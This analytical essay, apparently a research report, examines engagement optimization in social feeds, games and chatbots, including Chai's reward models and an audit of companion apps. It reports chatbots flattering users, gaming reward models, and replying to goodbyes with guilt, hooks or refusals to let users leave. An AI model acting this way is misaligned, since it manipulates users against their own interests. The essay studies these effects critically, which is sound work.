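The verdict is weak evidence about ranking. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. Jurors had to decide whether those designs had harmed one person, not how much a change in ranking raises use. Testimony from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, does bear on what companies measure. He said that the company doesn't always test new products for safety, Good Morning America reported. If a test doesn't measure harm, the company can't use harm as a guardrail in that test.

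YouTube also asks viewers what they thought of particular videos. Few people answer, so the company trained a model to predict what everyone else would have said and uses those predictions in ranking. This works much like a reward model, and the predictions can be rough. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounted for about 4% of the variation. On five-point scales nearly everyone picks 4 or 5, so one YouTube survey offered four positive options ("good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding") and only one negative option.

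A scale like that records how much someone valued a video, which a click doesn't. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows how much this can matter in a model without temptation or clickbait. A platform can recommend popular items, which everyone likes a bit, or niche items, which most people slightly dislike and a few love. Each user sees two recommended items and picks one or neither. If both are popular items with an average value of 1, the user picks one 84% of the time.

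Now suppose that 1% of users would get a value of 99 from niche items. Finding and serving these enthusiasts can raise their engagement only from 84% to 100%, which adds 0.16 percentage points to the overall average. Searching for them loses some clicks from everyone else, so a platform that maximizes engagement never searches if enthusiasts are rare enough. But serving them would raise average utility by almost 1 unit, from a base of 1.86. Besbes and colleagues calculate that, for a fairly patient platform, trying out niche items on everyone raises utility by 53% and lowers engagement by 0.12%.

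The 53% figure depends on an extreme assumption about how much the enthusiasts gain, but the mechanism is more general and also applies to chatbots. When a rater picks one answer over another, the pick counts once, whether the better answer saved them a minute or a month.

Giving users more control over their feeds is a poor substitute for surveys, because most people leave the settings alone. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Treating these settings as revealed preferences would give two very different answers about what people want.

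### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, giving more weight to exchanges between people, such as comments. Facebook reasoned that talking to friends is better for users than passively scrolling.

Facebook tested whether users agreed. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking than in a holdout group. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. Other measures, such as whether people found their feed relevant, changed little or not detectably.

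Comments are also a signal that people can raise by arguing. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer the posts come to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. In 2021 Facebook stopped boosting political posts for their predicted comments and shares. In an earlier 15-day test, Facebook added a prediction of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

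It is harder to say how much the 2018 change hurt or helped anyone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to ranking have usually moved well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Ranking may matter little to people's lives. But the experiments may also miss most of the effect because each user's friends and news sources stay the same, or large effects on a few people may disappear in the average. A chatbot company that added a well-being question to an A/B test to look for harm would have the same trouble interpreting a null result.

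### An audit of Twitter's feed

Outside researchers have measured more directly what engagement ranking selects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension covered the page and recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed before the person could see them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging how the author felt, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

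Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same time controls for whom that person follows. If someone follows angry accounts, both feeds will contain angrier tweets. The table shows the effect of ranking, in standard deviations of the ratings for tweets in the newest-first feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
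| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Ranking did slightly better than recency at finding tweets people said they wanted, but worse on political tweets. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed increases the time people spend. For political tweets, then, the company had behavioural evidence that ranking worked, but users' answers suggested it was choosing the wrong ones.

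The researchers had registered five main predictions in advance, and one failed. They expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, reasoning that platforms test for retention and that people are more likely to return to something that makes them feel good. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, anxiety and sadness. Specialists who knew roughly what Twitter optimized for still got the emotional effect partly wrong. Anyone who predicts a chatbot's personality from its developer's desire for retention is making the same kind of inference with less information.

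The audit's participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and rating twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the tweets, and its ratings gave similar results for the tweet authors' emotions and hostility. A more important limitation is that the audit covers one product at one time, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter.

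Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the data by account, using 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants with similar backgrounds. Musk's account appeared in the newest-first feeds of 94 of these people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Ranking also gave more visibility to accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted and to accounts that posted more agitating material. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for such differences. These correlations can't show whether Musk's prominence came from users' behaviour or from decisions inside the company. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat everything in that feed as evidence about human nature uncovered through optimization.

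The newest-first feed also has a bias, since it favours whoever posts most often. Six of its ten most widely seen accounts belonged to news organisations such as the *New York Times* and CNN, and none of the six made the top ten in the ranked feed. Some of the added anger in the ranked feed may therefore reflect the loss of frequent, dry news posts.

### What people ask for

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets in the same set that the person had most wanted to see. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. They also contained less partisanship and less hostility between political groups.

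Almost all of the political improvement in the new feed came from showing readers fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward their own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. So people asked for less anger, but also for more agreement with their own views.

This analysis was exploratory, and the third feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. In a variation, the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility. This greatly reduced hostility compared with both of the original feeds and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. A developer can apparently remove a good deal of objectionable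 content by changing the ranking only where users have no preference.

For chatbots, the difference between these feeds is more informative than the anger in Twitter's feed. Raters who compare chatbot answers are in much the same position as the survey participants, so the closest prediction from the audit is that training on their judgments produces agreement with little outrage. Training on replies or time spent would be closer to what Twitter did. That fits the general forecast better than the specific one.

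### When creators respond to the ranking

All of these comparisons vary what readers see, while the people who write posts go on writing for the platform as it is. Over time, creators learn what the ranking rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator makes one post and chooses an amount of quality x and an amount of gaming tricks z, such as clickbait or sensational language. In their simplest example:

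engagement = x + z

creator's cost = x + γz, where γ is less than 1

viewer's utility = x − z/t + α

Here γ is the cost of a trick relative to quality, t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a post made with no effort. The viewer walks away from any post with a utility below zero, and the platform shows the post with the highest engagement among the rest. The creator of that post receives 1, and every creator incurs the cost of their own post whether or not anyone sees it.

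When t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, a unit of tricks takes a tenth of the effort of a unit of quality, so a creator uses tricks first. The viewer tolerates them until z reaches 1, when utility falls to zero. Beyond that, the creator must add a unit of quality for each extra unit of tricks to keep the viewer from leaving. The most successful posts therefore contain a lot of both, which explains why good journalism can come with a bad headline. Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever viewers are alike and tricks take some effort, a post with more tricks never has less quality at equilibrium.

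With two creators, the game works like an auction in which losers also pay. At equilibrium each creator picks a total spend at random, with every amount from 0 to 1 equally likely. That gives the following averages for the post that the viewer sees:

| The platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
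| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking gets creators to put effort into quality, which random choice doesn't. But competition also leads them to add tricks until these cancel nearly all of the viewer's gain, and the viewer would be better off with random posts that nobody had worked on. Making tricks harder to produce doesn't necessarily help. If they took no effort, average quality would rise from 0.52 to 0.67, because creators could put all their effort into quality, though the viewer's utility would still be zero. In other settings, where viewers differ in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This comparison makes quality ranking look better than it would be in practice, since no real platform can observe quality directly.

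Some creators do behave like this. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a large share of the most popular American pages and groups for particular ethnic and religious identities. They mainly reposted copied material that had already drawn high engagement, which takes little effort.

The statistical support for the model is weaker. Immorlica and colleagues used the data from the Twitter audit, treating an author's anger as a proxy for tricks and a tweet's number of favourites as a proxy for quality. In the ranked feeds, the correlation between anger and favourites was 0.13, in the predicted direction. But favourites are also a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted favourites without any extra quality.

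### Whether chatbots have an equivalent

A chatbot's answers mostly come from the model itself rather than from outside creators competing to supply them, and training changes the model. In human-feedback training, the model takes the creators' place and the reward model takes the place of the ranking. Creators use tricks when tricks raise their score more than quality does for the same effort. The same condition applies to the model, with the KL penalty in place of effort. That penalty grows as the model moves away from its original behavior, so the tricks that incur the least penalty are habits the model already has.

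In the creator game, creators have to combine tricks with quality because viewers can leave. That constraint doesn't carry over as easily to preference learning, since a rater who must choose between two answers can't leave. Users of a live product can, so a developer who measures retention restores some of the pressure for quality, but also faces the same problems with slow effects that Facebook and YouTube ran into.

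Chatbot experiments should be more informative than feed experiments in one respect. If Facebook removes its clickbait filters for 1% of users, creators have little reason to change what they write, so the test doesn't measure the increase in clickbait that would follow a full launch. A chatbot writes its own answers, so a test includes the new answers from the first day. The developer can also train the model not to use a trick once someone has noticed it, whereas a platform can only demote posts that use the trick and wait for creators to find another.

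Closer equivalents of the creators are the people and companies outside the model. Companies that compete on public chatbot leaderboards have a reason to submit whatever voters reward, and people who want chatbots to recommend their products have a reason to write web pages that chatbots will pick up when they search. A developer who tests only on their own users would miss how these companies and people adapt.

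## Games: matchmaking, difficulty and spending

A game company can adjust much more than a ranking. It sets a player's opponents, the difficulty of a level and the price of continuing, and it can change all of these for one player at a time. If live testing reliably pushed products toward exploiting users, games would be a good place to see it.

### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

Most competitive online games try to pair people of similar skill, on the assumption that players enjoy a close match. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed pairing players so that as few as possible stop playing. The title stands for "engagement optimized matchmaking", and most of the team worked at the game publisher Electronic Arts. In one of the company's popular games, the chance that someone would stop playing for a week varied with their last three results, shown here with the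 most recent last:

| Last three results | Stopped playing |
|---|---|
| Draw-loss-win, loss-loss-win, loss-draw-win or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw-loss-loss, loss-win-loss or loss-draw-loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win-win-loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

For a player who has lost two matches in a row, winning the next one instead of losing it is associated with a risk of quitting that is about 2.4 percentage points lower. The difference is only 1.2 points for a player who has won two in a row. A company that wants to keep both players therefore has a reason to let the one who has been losing win.

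The proposed system starts with a skill rating, which gives the probability of each result for any two players. A second model predicts each player's risk of stopping after each result. The risk for a pair is then

risk(i, j) = Σ P(result) × [risk to i after that result + risk to j after that result]

Finally, an algorithm picks the set of pairs with the lowest total risk. Mathematicians call this minimum-weight perfect matching, where "perfect" means that everyone gets exactly one opponent. A hundred players can pair up in about 10^78 ways, too many to check individually, but known algorithms find the best set in a time that grows at most with the cube of the number of players.

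This example uses four players and the risks in the table. It assumes that there are no draws, that equally skilled players each win half the time, and that a strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time. Skill-based matching pairs A with B and C with D. The engagement-based system pairs A with C and B with D (or A with D and B with C, which gives the same total).

| Player | Last two results | Risk with skill-based matching | Risk with engagement-based matching |
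|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | Two losses | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| B, strong | Two wins | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| C, weak | Two wins | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| D, weak | Two wins | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Total | | 16.8% | 16.3% |

The total falls because A gets a nearly certain win when A most needs one. As a result, C and D get matches they will probably lose, and the objective accounts for this harm only through their slightly higher risk of leaving.

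Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation built from 36.9 million real matches, not in live play, and the paper is no evidence that any particular game matches players this way. In each round, the simulation drew a pool of players, paired them, and used the models to determine who won and who would stop playing for at least eight hours. With pools of 200 to 500 players, engagement-based matching kept 0.3% to 0.9% more players than skill-based matching, or 0.7% on average. With pools of 100 it kept 1.2% fewer, and including those lowers the average gain to about 0.3%.

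The paper also suggests that a 0.7% gain would compound to 15% over 20 rounds. The simulation can't support this, because it drew new players with new histories every time. In a real game, C's history would include the arranged loss, so C might need a win in the next match.

In their theory, fair matches are best for retention if only the next result matters and two draws lose fewer players than a win and a loss. The company should then match equals to get as many draws as possible. But in this game about 20% of matches ended in a draw whatever the gap in skill, which may be why skill-based matching did little better than random pairing in the simulation.

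A later study reports larger gains. According to *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026), from the operations research association INFORMS, a model that plans over many matches raised engagement by 4% to 6% compared with skill-based matching. This study also analyzed past matches, using data from 5.4 million games on the chess site Lichess, and the result depends on players responding to a new system as the model predicts.

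### Fair matches in a live test

The best live evidence on matchmaking suggests the opposite. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes an A/B test in the shooting game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. For a month in early 2024, the company gave skill less weight in matchmaking for half of its North American players. It then split players by skill into ten groups of equal size and compared each with its counterpart in the control group.

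Fewer players returned within 14 days in every group except the most skilled 10%, where more did. The least skilled 80% quit matches more often, and lopsided matches became more common for everyone. The least skilled 20% to 30% also got fewer kills per minute. Activision concedes that the change in returning players "may appear small" but expects it to compound, because if the weakest players leave, those just above them become the weakest and start losing more, and so on up the scale. This is plausible, but the one-month test was too short to observe it.

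Activision was describing its own system, so its claims should be read with some caution. It gives the sizes of these effects only in charts. Friends can also play together across the two halves of a test, which would normally make the measured difference too small. But the company says it has run this type of test at various times over five years, and a related test in the 2019 *Modern Warfare* is harder to dismiss. Activision kept protection for the weakest 25% of players and loosened matching for everyone else. Within two weeks there were fewer players, more of them were quitting matches and total hours had fallen.

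Activision also tried matching players more strictly by skill. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the most skilled had a worse time, and the company decided against the change, citing balance. If it had only counted how many players benefited, it would have launched the change. Perhaps the best players matter to the business out of proportion to their number, though Activision doesn't say so.

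Asking players what they want would probably have produced a third answer. Some players want a mode that ignores skill. Skilled players enjoy random matching partly because it puts them in games with less skilled players, who don't enjoy it. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) says past tests suggest that weak and average players would avoid such a mode, leaving the experts to play each other.

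This result counts against a simple version of the specific forecast. The fairer system improved retention, at least for most players, so the company had a reason to prefer it even if it didn't value fairness for its own sake. The result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, because Activision compared two strengths of skill-based matching and never tried to time players' wins. A system could keep matches mostly fair and still give an easy one to a player who is about to leave.

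### Adjusting the difficulty

In single-player games, which have no opponents to assign, a company can still change the difficulty. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), by Xue, Wu and colleagues at Electronic Arts, describes a system that does this. It models a player's progress as a network of stages, with a probability for each move between them, and adjusts those probabilities to keep the player in the game for as long as possible. The company used the system in several games and saw engagement rise by up to 9%, with no clear effect on revenue.

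Keeping people playing for as long as possible is a strange goal for a game that has an end. In a hypothetical game of 20 levels, players retry each level until they win, and each loss makes 5% of them quit for good.

| Chance of winning a round | Average rounds played | Players who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 80% | 22 | 78% |
| 50% | 24.9 | 38% |
| 35% | 25.6 | 17% |
| 20% | 24.3 | 3% |

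The difficulty setting that produces the most play is one at which five out of six people give up before the end. A system optimizing for play could find that setting without anyone intending the outcome. If the company keeps adding levels, however, the easiest game keeps people playing longest. Optimizing the same metric can therefore frustrate players or help them, depending on how much is left to play.

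Helping players worked better in the best-documented experiment. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studies a free mobile puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*, in which players match coloured pieces and can buy "extras" that make a level easier. After level 40, and every 20 levels from then on, players reach a gate, where they can either wait five days or pay about $1 to go straight through.

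Harder levels seemed to bring in more money. In the company's own data, players were more likely to spend money in a round on a level that took more attempts to pass, with a correlation of 0.55. The company then ran an experiment on 330,000 people who had passed level 20 but played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. For a random 42% of them, the software laid out easier boards, and the less someone had played, the easier the board.

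On the first day, the chance of winning a round rose from 37% to 51%, and people played 6.8 rounds instead of 5.6. The share who came back the next day rose from 29.5% to 32.2%. Over 30 days, play rose by about 20%. Players were less likely to use an extra in any one round, as the company had feared, but they played enough more rounds to spend more overall. They also became more willing to pay at the gates. Using typical industry prices, Ascarza and colleagues estimated the added revenue at 7 or 8 cents per player over the month, about four-fifths of it from purchases.

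Here the company would have made the game harder if it had relied on the logs, and the experiment prevented that mistake. Testing made the game more pleasant, but it's less clear that it served the players. The five-day wait exists so that players will pay to skip it, and easier levels made them more impatient to get past it. Players also couldn't see the help, so someone who came back after a quiet week and won more could reasonably conclude that they had got better at the game. Like flattery from a chatbot, an arranged win gives people too high an opinion of how well they did. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether players would have minded had they known.

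Some studios try to measure enjoyment separately. In mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*, a speaker from King, which makes the game, explains how the company uses player data to separate fun from difficulty and to weed out bad levels. King found that longer levels are less likely to be fun, and that a very hard level should be short. A company that wanted only minutes of play would have little reason to study this. This is King's description of its own work, without published results, but it fits the findings from Activision and the puzzle-game experiment that bad design also makes a company lose players.

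### Who pays in a free game

Free-to-play games get much of their revenue from a small minority of players. In the puzzle game, about 4% of players ever paid, and more than 99% of those who gave up within 28 days had spent nothing. The easier boards raised revenue from earlier spenders more than twice as much as from the average player, and 94% of that increase came from purchases. Players who had been stuck on a level responded to the easier boards by playing more than others did, but their spending mostly rose no more than anyone else's.

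Discounts seem to mainly affect the same minority. *Quantity discounts on a virtual good* (Levitt, List and colleagues) reports an experiment on more than 14 million people in which King cut prices for large purchases by between 9% and 70%. Revenue barely changed. Almost nobody started paying because of the discounts, and all the observed changes came from existing customers.

In *Results of a massive experiment on virtual currency endowments and money demand*, Živić, Andjelković and colleagues (2017) assigned 575,000 new players of the football management game *Top Eleven* to separate copies of the game world that differed only in how much free currency newcomers started with. Over 28 days, players who received more free currency also spent more real money on it. One explanation is that, because players bid against each other for footballers, the gifts pushed up prices and everyone needed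 more currency to compete. That would resemble the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found on social media. Živić and colleagues also suggest that a larger gift makes any single price look small, or that spending becomes a habit. They mention unpublished company data in which neuroticism predicted buying and spending better than the other major personality traits did.

*Price Discrimination and Big Data* (Pape, Helmers and colleagues, 2021) used experimental data on about 300,000 players of a puzzle game with the same kind of gates, which was then only three months old. In simulations, charging everyone the best single price raised profit by 340%, while charging each player the most they would pay raised it by 347%. Both gains came at the players' expense. These are a model's predictions for one new and badly priced game, but they suggest that a company doesn't need to know much about individuals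 to take more money from them, and may only need to find the right setting for the average player.

Loot boxes, whose contents the buyer learns only after paying, raise the most serious concern about the people who spend most. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers. The severity of gambling problems accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot-box spending, compared with 0.4% for other in-game purchases. Close and colleagues (2021) combined several such surveys in *Secondary analysis of loot box data*. Spending rose with gambling problems but not with income, which suggests that the heaviest buyers are not simply rich. The top 5% of buyers in these data accounted for about half of the spending.

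Surveys can't establish whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Either way, a change that draws more money from people with gambling problems looks the same in a company's A/B test as one that pleases wealthy fans.

### When a few users move the average

Suppose that out of 1,000 players, 960 spend nothing, 30 spend $5 a month and 10 spend $100. Average spending is $1.15. A new version gets the top ten to spend $130 each but is so irritating that a tenth of the other players quit. The average across the original 1,000 rises to about $1.44, a gain of 25%, although 99 people have left and only ten are spending more. A retention guardrail would catch this, but it would miss a version that made the other 990 unhappier without causing them to quit.

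Heavy spenders also make tests less reliable. With the spending pattern above and 100,000 players in each group, average spending has to move by almost 8% before analysts can rule out chance at the usual standard. A company may therefore detect only large effects on its best customers and miss moderate effects, good or bad.

Chatbot developers face a version of this problem when they train on user signals. The matchmaking results are the least relevant to them, because a chatbot doesn't need one user to lose so that another can win. Hidden difficulty adjustment is a closer parallel, but it treats each player differently according to recent behaviour, whereas standard human-feedback training pools everyone's reactions to produce one model for all users. Experiments have shown that such a model can still learn to single out susceptible users.

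The concentration of use carries over more directly to preference learning, because people who rate often have more influence if a developer counts every rating equally. Suppose that 1% of users supply a third of all ratings and pick a flattering answer over a plain one 90% of the time, while the other 99% pick the flattering answer only 45% of the time. The flattering answer is then chosen in 60% of the pooled comparisons, although nearly all users lean against it. With the formula from ideal training, β = 0.1 and a starting model that flatters in 10% of its answers, the trained model flatters everyone about 87% of the time. If the developer gives each user equal weight instead, the flattering answer is chosen in about 45% of comparisons, and the trained model flatters less than 2% of the time.

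Weighting by user might therefore be an easy fix for flattery, but it also reduces the influence of people who can be heavy users because a product is unusually good for them. A programmer who rates fifty answers a day may know more about good code than fifty people who each rate one. The ratings alone don't distinguish that programmer from someone who keeps coming back for compliments.

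## Chai: a companion app trained to lengthen conversations

Chai is a companion app whose users chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) reports live experiments by the app's developer, Chai Research, that aimed to lengthen conversations and bring more users back. The experiments used a reward model that learned from users' behaviour instead of from paid raters. This work is a closer precedent for general chatbots than feeds or games are, because the app generated its own replies and the reward model chose among them.

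### Turning behaviour into labels

The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an open model that is tiny by current standards, fine-tuned on novels. Fine-tuning it on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

Irvine and colleagues tried three ways of labelling Chai's replies. The continuation label counts a reply as good if the user sends at least a set number of messages after it. A threshold of two messages worked best. With that threshold, the first four replies in a six-reply conversation count as good and the last two as bad. The retry label counts a reply as good unless the user pressed the button that asks for another version. The third label came from star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies.

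The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. Each conversation appears once for every reply, so there were far fewer separate conversations. The team trained versions of GPT-2, an even smaller model, to predict the label from the recent conversation and the reply. GPT-J then drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

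Shapira and colleagues analysed this kind of selection. It doesn't change GPT-J, and with four drafts it can make a type of reply at most four times as common. Drawing 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14% but took four times as much computation. Adding one second of delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Conversations got longer as the reward model trained on more data. Each tenfold increase in examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, and with 24 million examples conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model. About 14 of those 50 points came from giving the reward model more of the conversation as input. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. Irvine and colleagues put the largest gain at 70% in their abstract, but the highest figure in their text and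 tables is 54%, for a set-up that also used a better version of GPT-J.

They then followed new users for 30 days, in groups of at least 10,000, to compare reward models trained on different labels:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another version | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
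| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the first row probably is lower. The abstract presents the 30% gain in retention as a result of the 70% gain in length, yet the model with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 17%. All three models cut requests for another version by about the same amount, so that can't explain the differences in retention either.

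These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users came back on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% gain would mean that 13 came back with one. Chai doesn't give the underlying rates.

The results fit the general forecast fairly well. Training on continued conversation mainly produced longer conversations, and training on a different label from the same users had a different effect. The results don't show that users got flattery or emotional hooks, because Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the favoured replies said. They also did not measure users' mood, relationships or satisfaction with the time they spent. They did release the data and models, so outsiders could examine the replies.

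Some of the gain probably came from better writing. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one that predicted the top rating of four stars had no clear effect. Users had given four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. Avoiding bad replies therefore seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones, which makes sense for a weak model that often wrote nonsense.

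The measure of length also leaves out the people most at risk of compulsive use. Half of all conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and a few had over 5,000. These extremes made the average unstable, so the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. If a change had lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 300, that conversation would have dropped out of the average.

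### Safety filters and blended models

Chai's next experiment tested whether unsafe language keeps users. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, trained chatbots on corrections that users had made to replies. A chatbot trained on all the corrections retained 27.6% more users after 30 days than the original model, while one trained only on the safe corrections retained 20.6% more. Adding a filter for unsafe messages to the first chatbot raised its gain to 34.5%. Users' corrections seem to have helped more than safety did, and a light filter may have helped a little more. The paper gives no margins of error, and a 7-point gap could be due to chance if the margins were like those in the reward-model experiment.

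In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three small models take turns at random within the same conversation, each continuing from what the others had written. Over 30 days, the blend retained users better than any of its members alone. It also did better than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 25 billion for the three small models combined. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is uneven because the small models had extra training on conversations and used Chai's reward-model selection. Comparing the blend with its own members is fairer and suggests that users liked the variety, though the team didn't test why the blend worked.

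Chai Research's research page, *Applied Research*, lists no paper after January 2024, but it describes continued work on human-feedback training and on routing users between models, with engagement and monetization as the measures of success. Meta has since described a larger programme of the same kind for its AI characters in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

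An app trained to lengthen conversations has the most to gain when a user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users often say goodbye before they go. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 12% to 23% included a goodbye, and long conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companion's reply, with 200 replies per app:

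| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast. Their definition of manipulation is broad. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say. In 13% of the manipulative replies, or about 5% of all replies from the five apps, the companion physically held the user back or refused to let them go.

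To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of these replies (with a more neutral control), then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
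|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 70 |

Participants who stayed mostly did so out of curiosity, annoyance or politeness. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the promise of "one more thing" made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. It worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15.

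The most effective reply caused no measurable resentment, so a company that tested these replies for retention as well as messages might drop the clingy ones and keep the "one more thing" reply. But the evidence on resentment is weaker than the evidence on messages, because people judged a single exchange with an imaginary app, and someone who heard "one more thing" every night might well get tired of it.

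### Training or character design

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether manipulative goodbyes come from training on engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of other training. Chai's continuation label gives a reason to suspect engagement training. Conversations usually end after a goodbye, so a plain "good night" would almost always be labeled a bad reply. Only replies after which the user stayed would be labeled good, and a reward model could learn from them to prefer hooks.

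Yet Chai's rate of 13.5% was the lowest of the five apps that used these tactics. Its methods may have changed in the two years between its paper and the audit, and the retry label may have discouraged replies that annoyed people. If Chai was still choosing the best of four drafts, selection could have produced that rate only if more than 3% of the drafts were already manipulative. Training on other signals can have the opposite effect. A model that Meta trained on users' heart reactions began to end conversations early.

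Designers can also write clinginess into a character directly, without any training on engagement. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the auditors picked popular characters at random, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. A possessive boyfriend character may object to a goodbye because his author wrote him that way. De Freitas's group did this itself. For an earlier experiment, it told a model to play a companion who "can talk nonstop for hours", and it later programmed its companion to check on users who had been silent for two minutes.

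The audit compares apps that differ in their models, training, instructions and characters, so it can't separate the effects of each. Chai's own experiments come closer because users in every group could choose among the app's characters, and Chai randomly assigned which reward model, if any, selected the replies. The gains in conversation length and retention therefore came from the reward model. But Irvine and colleagues didn't report how the replies to goodbyes changed, and nobody seems to have compared how often the same characters give manipulative goodbyes with and without engagement training.

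### Loneliness after minutes, weeks and months

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a human stranger, while watching YouTube had no clear effect. In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale after a chat with a companion and by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions, so the benefit came from how the researchers had written the companion, not from training on engagement.

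The relief from loneliness may not accumulate. In one study, 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week, and their loneliness was about 6 points lower after a session than before it. Their loneliness also declined over the week, but it declined at least as fast in a control group that only filled in the daily survey.

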